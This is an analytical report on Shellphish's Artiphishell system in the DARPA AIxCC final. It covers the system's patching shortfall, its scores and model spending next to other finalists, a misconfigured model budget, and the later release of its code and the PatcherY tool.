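Artiphishell's main weakness in patching was its small number of patches. It had 39% as many correct patches as correct PoVs, compared with 72% for Team Atlanta and 68% for Trail of Bits. The configuration error may have reduced the number, and strict checks may have rejected some good patches. Nobody has published how many candidates the checks rejected.

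If the checks were the reason, they were too strict for the contest's scoring. The patch in the 12-hour example would be worth submitting even at a 50% chance of being correct, because it would add 4.5 points if correct and lose only 0.11 if wrong, provided that the system didn't bundle it. Strict checks would make more sense for a software maintainer, because someone has to review every wrong patch.

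## Results in the final and the released code

Artiphishell finished the final in fifth place with 135.9 points. Team Atlanta won with 392.8, followed by Trail of Bits with 219.4, Theori with 210.7 and Fuzzing Brain with 153.7. According to Carney's slides, the top three received $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, so Shellphish won no prize money in this round. However, Trail of Bits (2025) reported that each team was offered $200,000 for integration work.

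Patches and bundles account for almost 90% of the gap between Artiphishell and the winner, Team Atlanta's system. Artiphishell earned 117 fewer points for patches, 111 fewer for bundles and 32 fewer for PoVs, but 2.5 more for SARIF assessments.

Artiphishell produced 28 correct PoVs and 11 correct patches, so it found about 17 flaws that it didn't successfully patch. Its average patch and average bundle together earned about 8.5 points. At that rate, nine more patches with bundles would have moved it past Theori into third place, and all 17 would have brought it to about 281 points, still more than 100 behind Team Atlanta.

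Wrong submissions were not the problem. On the organizers' scoreboard, 94.8% of Artiphishell's submissions were correct, the highest share of any finalist.

The organizers gave every finalist two awards. Shellphish received "Best Telemetry", for reporting its system's activity and model use, and "The Doctor is In", for a patch pass rate above 95%, based on 11 patches.

### The budget fault and the unspent money

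Shellphish published its own account, *Shellphish x AIxCC Post-Mortem*, on August 22, 2025. Zhang and colleagues cite it for several faults in the system and name one, a wrongly configured budget for language models. Their spending figures fit that explanation:

| Team | Total points | Cloud | Models | Points per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $73,900 | $29,400 | 3.80 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $18,500 | $21,100 | 5.54 |
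| Theori | 210.7 | $20,300 | $11,500 | 6.63 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | $63,200 | $12,200 | 2.04 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | $54,900 | $2,900 | 2.35 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | $38,700 | $1,100 | 2.64 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | $7,100 | $600 | 1.25 |

Artiphishell used about 65% of its cloud budget but only 6% of its model budget. Across 53 challenges, including five unscored ones, it spent an average of $55 per challenge on models, while Team Atlanta's system spent $555. Most of Artiphishell's model spending went to Anthropic, and only about $400 went to OpenAI.

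If Artiphishell's spending limit was set too low, the agents that write inputs and patches would stop once the model service rejected their requests, while the fuzzers, which need no language model, would keep running on the rented machines. That could explain why the system found so many more flaws than it patched. However, Zhang and colleagues don't report which components the wrong setting stopped or for how long, and strict patch checks could have produced the same result. The low spending and the wrong setting are both documented, but the link between the setting and the missing patches is an inference.

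Shellphish probably did not intend to spend so little. The scoring did not reward saving money, and the team had used models heavily before the final. UC Santa Barbara's *Open AI 10 Billion Tokens* describes a "massive computational budget" that went into developing Artiphishell.

But a team could spend little on models and still score well. 42-b3yond-6ug spent only $1,100 on model use, and its system earned 70.1 points for PoVs, second only to Team Atlanta's. That system relied on fuzzing and used models for minor jobs such as writing seeds, while Artiphishell depended on models for much more.

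Patching can be cheap too. In the experiment with Claude Code, Zhang and colleagues paid $119.53 for three runs on each of the 63 planted flaws. Artiphishell's $2,900 would have covered that cost 24 times. However, Claude Code started with the organizers' PoVs, while Artiphishell's money also had to cover finding flaws, tracing their causes and reviewing the patches.

The seven teams rank in the same order by model spending as by score, except that Theori and Fuzzing Brain are swapped. This doesn't show that spending more on models raised the score, because a system that finds more crashes also makes more model calls to patch them.

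Grammar Guy can't have cost more than $2,900 in the final. Before the results, Trail of Bits had reported that it used a sizable part of the model budget, which can be true only of practice runs or of its share of the $2,900.

### Breadth and reliability

According to Zhang and colleagues, Artiphishell covered more techniques than any other finalist's system, but reliability problems limited how many of them earned points. Team Atlanta's Atlantis also came from a large research team that had pursued many ideas at once, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the two systems' different results to execution.

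Atlantis scored in all seven phases of the contest, even though a fault kept it from working on any challenges from the Java library Apache POI. Team Atlanta wrote that the contest "demanded extreme engineering reliability alongside novel approaches".

Using many techniques helps if they fail independently. Artiphishell's two patchers probably failed on different bugs, but both needed a language model, as did the agents that wrote PoVs and the component that wrote grammars. One wrong budget setting could therefore weaken all of them at once.

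Artiphishell was also behind from early on. Of the 17.8 points separating it from Fuzzing Brain, 15.2 were in Java, where nearly all the flaws came early. In C, Artiphishell finished within seven points of Theori, which had the third-highest total in that language, but the gap might have been wider if Theori's system had not stopped working after the fourth phase.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a system could have reached the top three with ordinary fuzzing and a simple patching agent if it had run both reliably. The scores make this plausible, since at Team Atlanta's averages a PoV, a patch and a bundle for one flaw earned a total of about 11 points, and 19 such flaws would have matched Theori's score. However, the 34 flaws that the plain fuzzer found and the 33 that Claude Code correctly patched only partly overlap, and both experiments were easier than the contest.

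These results don't establish how good Artiphishell's techniques were. Zhang and colleagues warn that a low score may come from weak techniques, outages or strategic choices, and that they "cannot tell them apart". A high score is more informative, because a system needs working methods to earn one. Artiphishell's accuracy is therefore better evidence about its design than its low total score.

### The released code

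Four of the seven finalist systems, including Artiphishell, were already public when the organizers announced the results in August 2025. DARPA now lists all seven as open source. AIxCC's archive has two GitHub releases, and the one from the final is the version built for OSS-Fuzz.

Most software maintainers would find the final version difficult to run. In the contest, its 53 components ran on a cluster of machines that the team set up in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The system also needs commercial language models, which it calls through LiteLLM, an open-source library that provides one interface to models from several companies.

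A project without a fuzzing harness would need one before Artiphishell could run on it. AIxCC's archive includes SHERPA, a separate tool that generates harnesses. It also includes the software for the contest server, which sent out the challenges and received the submissions. Running Artiphishell as it ran in the final would require that server's functions too.

Running costs are another obstacle. Artiphishell spent $57,800 in total, or about $1,090 per challenge and $1,050 per correct submission. Carney's slides give a much lower figure of about $152 per successful task across all the teams. But the teams spent $359,000 in total and made about 430 correct submissions by Zhang and colleagues' count, or about $830 per correct submission. The organizers presumably counted successes more broadly, perhaps including duplicates.

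Zhang and colleagues say that individual developers and small teams need cheap systems that run on a single machine. They also see a need for standard interfaces and a complete process that takes a maintainer from a reported bug to a submitted patch.

The contest data would help outsiders study the released code. The organizers planned to publish the data and telemetry in October 2025, once maintainers had received reports of the real flaws, but Zhang and colleagues' 2026 paper describes the data as still awaiting DARPA's official release.

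### PatcherY as a separate tool

Shellphish also released PatcherY separately. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates PatcherY's public repository to September 6, 2025, and lists a two-clause BSD license. That license allows commercial use and modification as long as the copyright notice and license text remain.

PatcherY is much easier to try than all of Artiphishell. It installs as a Python package, although the developer setup also downloads test data and builds a software container of about 8 GB. The user supplies inputs including the program's source code, its language, a script for running it and a crash report, and PatcherY writes a patch file. One example in the documentation takes about ten minutes with all checks. PatcherY can also rank patches that have passed its checks. A maintainer would still need a fuzzer or another tool to find the crash.

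The documentation still shows that PatcherY began as a research tool. The default model is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, though users can select another. One debugging example contains folder names from a developer's computer. A maintainer would probably have to adapt PatcherY before using it regularly.

### The company and later use

Wil Gibbs, the Shellphish member who gave Zhang and colleagues the team's internal white paper, now runs a startup also called Artiphishell. Arizona State University's *From hackademic to funded founder* describes him as betting $1.5 million on turning the academic work into something businesses will use.

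The website of F4 Fund, an investor, describes the company as offering "validated, evidence-based security findings" instead of large numbers of alerts. The contest results give some support to that claim, because 90% of Artiphishell's counted PoVs were correct. But the commercial product may differ from the contest system, and customers' software may not have ready-made harnesses.

Each of the seven finalists' systems also found at least one flaw that nobody had planted. Zhang and colleagues count 25 such flaws in 10 projects and report that the systems patched 12 of them. Woeste writes in *Hack to the Future* that the security firm Ada Logics reproduced 27 issues from the contest before reporting any to maintainers.

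Some of those issues turned out not to matter for security. Apache POI's maintainers, for example, warn users to expect any type of exception when the library processes a document, so they don't treat an exception alone as a vulnerability. Woeste suggests that systems should check a project's documentation for such rules before reporting a flaw. A contest PoV shows that a program fails on a certain input, but a maintainer also has to know whether an attacker could exploit the failure.

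Three other teams have continued to find flaws in public software. Woeste reports these results:

- Fuzzing Brain found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects. Maintainers confirmed 43 and have fixed 36.
- 42-b3yond-6ug found 12 in and around the Linux kernel, and 10 in other programs.
- Team Atlanta found 25 in 16 projects. Maintainers have fixed nine and confirmed eight more.

Woeste lists no later discoveries by Shellphish. The list may be incomplete, and a company that works for private customers might not publish what it finds.

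Team Atlanta made its discoveries with OSS-CRS, a Georgia Tech project that provides a common platform for these systems. According to *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), a podcast from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), OSS-CRS aims to let users combine the best components from different systems. The foundation now hosts OSS-CRS and Fuzzing Brain's system, and it has accepted a third tool, which Woeste does not name.

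Artiphishell's components could be more useful on a common platform than inside a system of 53 parts. A maintainer could, for example, combine Grammar Guy with another team's patcher. Researchers could also measure what each component contributes, and Zhang and colleagues say that the OSS-CRS project is working toward such tests. Neither they nor Woeste mentions any Artiphishell component that already runs on OSS-CRS.

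### What stronger models change

Zhang and colleagues expect stronger language models to allow simpler systems that need less human help. They cite advances in early 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and Team Atlanta's tests of coding agents that write patches. But they argue that combining models with conventional tools remains useful because models still hallucinate and give different answers from one run to the next.

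In a system like Artiphishell, a stronger model might take over work that now needs separate components for seeds, grammars and annotations, which would leave fewer settings to get wrong. The sanitizer would still be useful, because it can confirm a crash however the model produced the input.

Better models seem likely to find some of the flaws that every finalist missed. Two of these, both in curl, required inputs that had gone through several steps of encoding or encryption, and the models' errors accumulated with each step. Zhang and colleagues suggest that tools could check the intermediate results.

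Other misses had more to do with how the systems used their tools. For example, a system could have temporarily patched the easy PDFBox flaw that kept holding up the fuzzer, but none tried. No team used language models to deal with the unusual builds and other setup problems that lost the finalists points. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether doing so could make systems more reliable.

Wang and colleagues' comparison of Kumushi and Codex partly tests whether conventional program analysis still helps. Fewer of Kumushi's patches treated only the symptom, which suggests that its added analysis helps, but Codex traced the mruby fault that Kumushi missed. The comparison covered only patching in C and C++, so it does not show whether a strong model could replace Artiphishell's methods for finding flaws.
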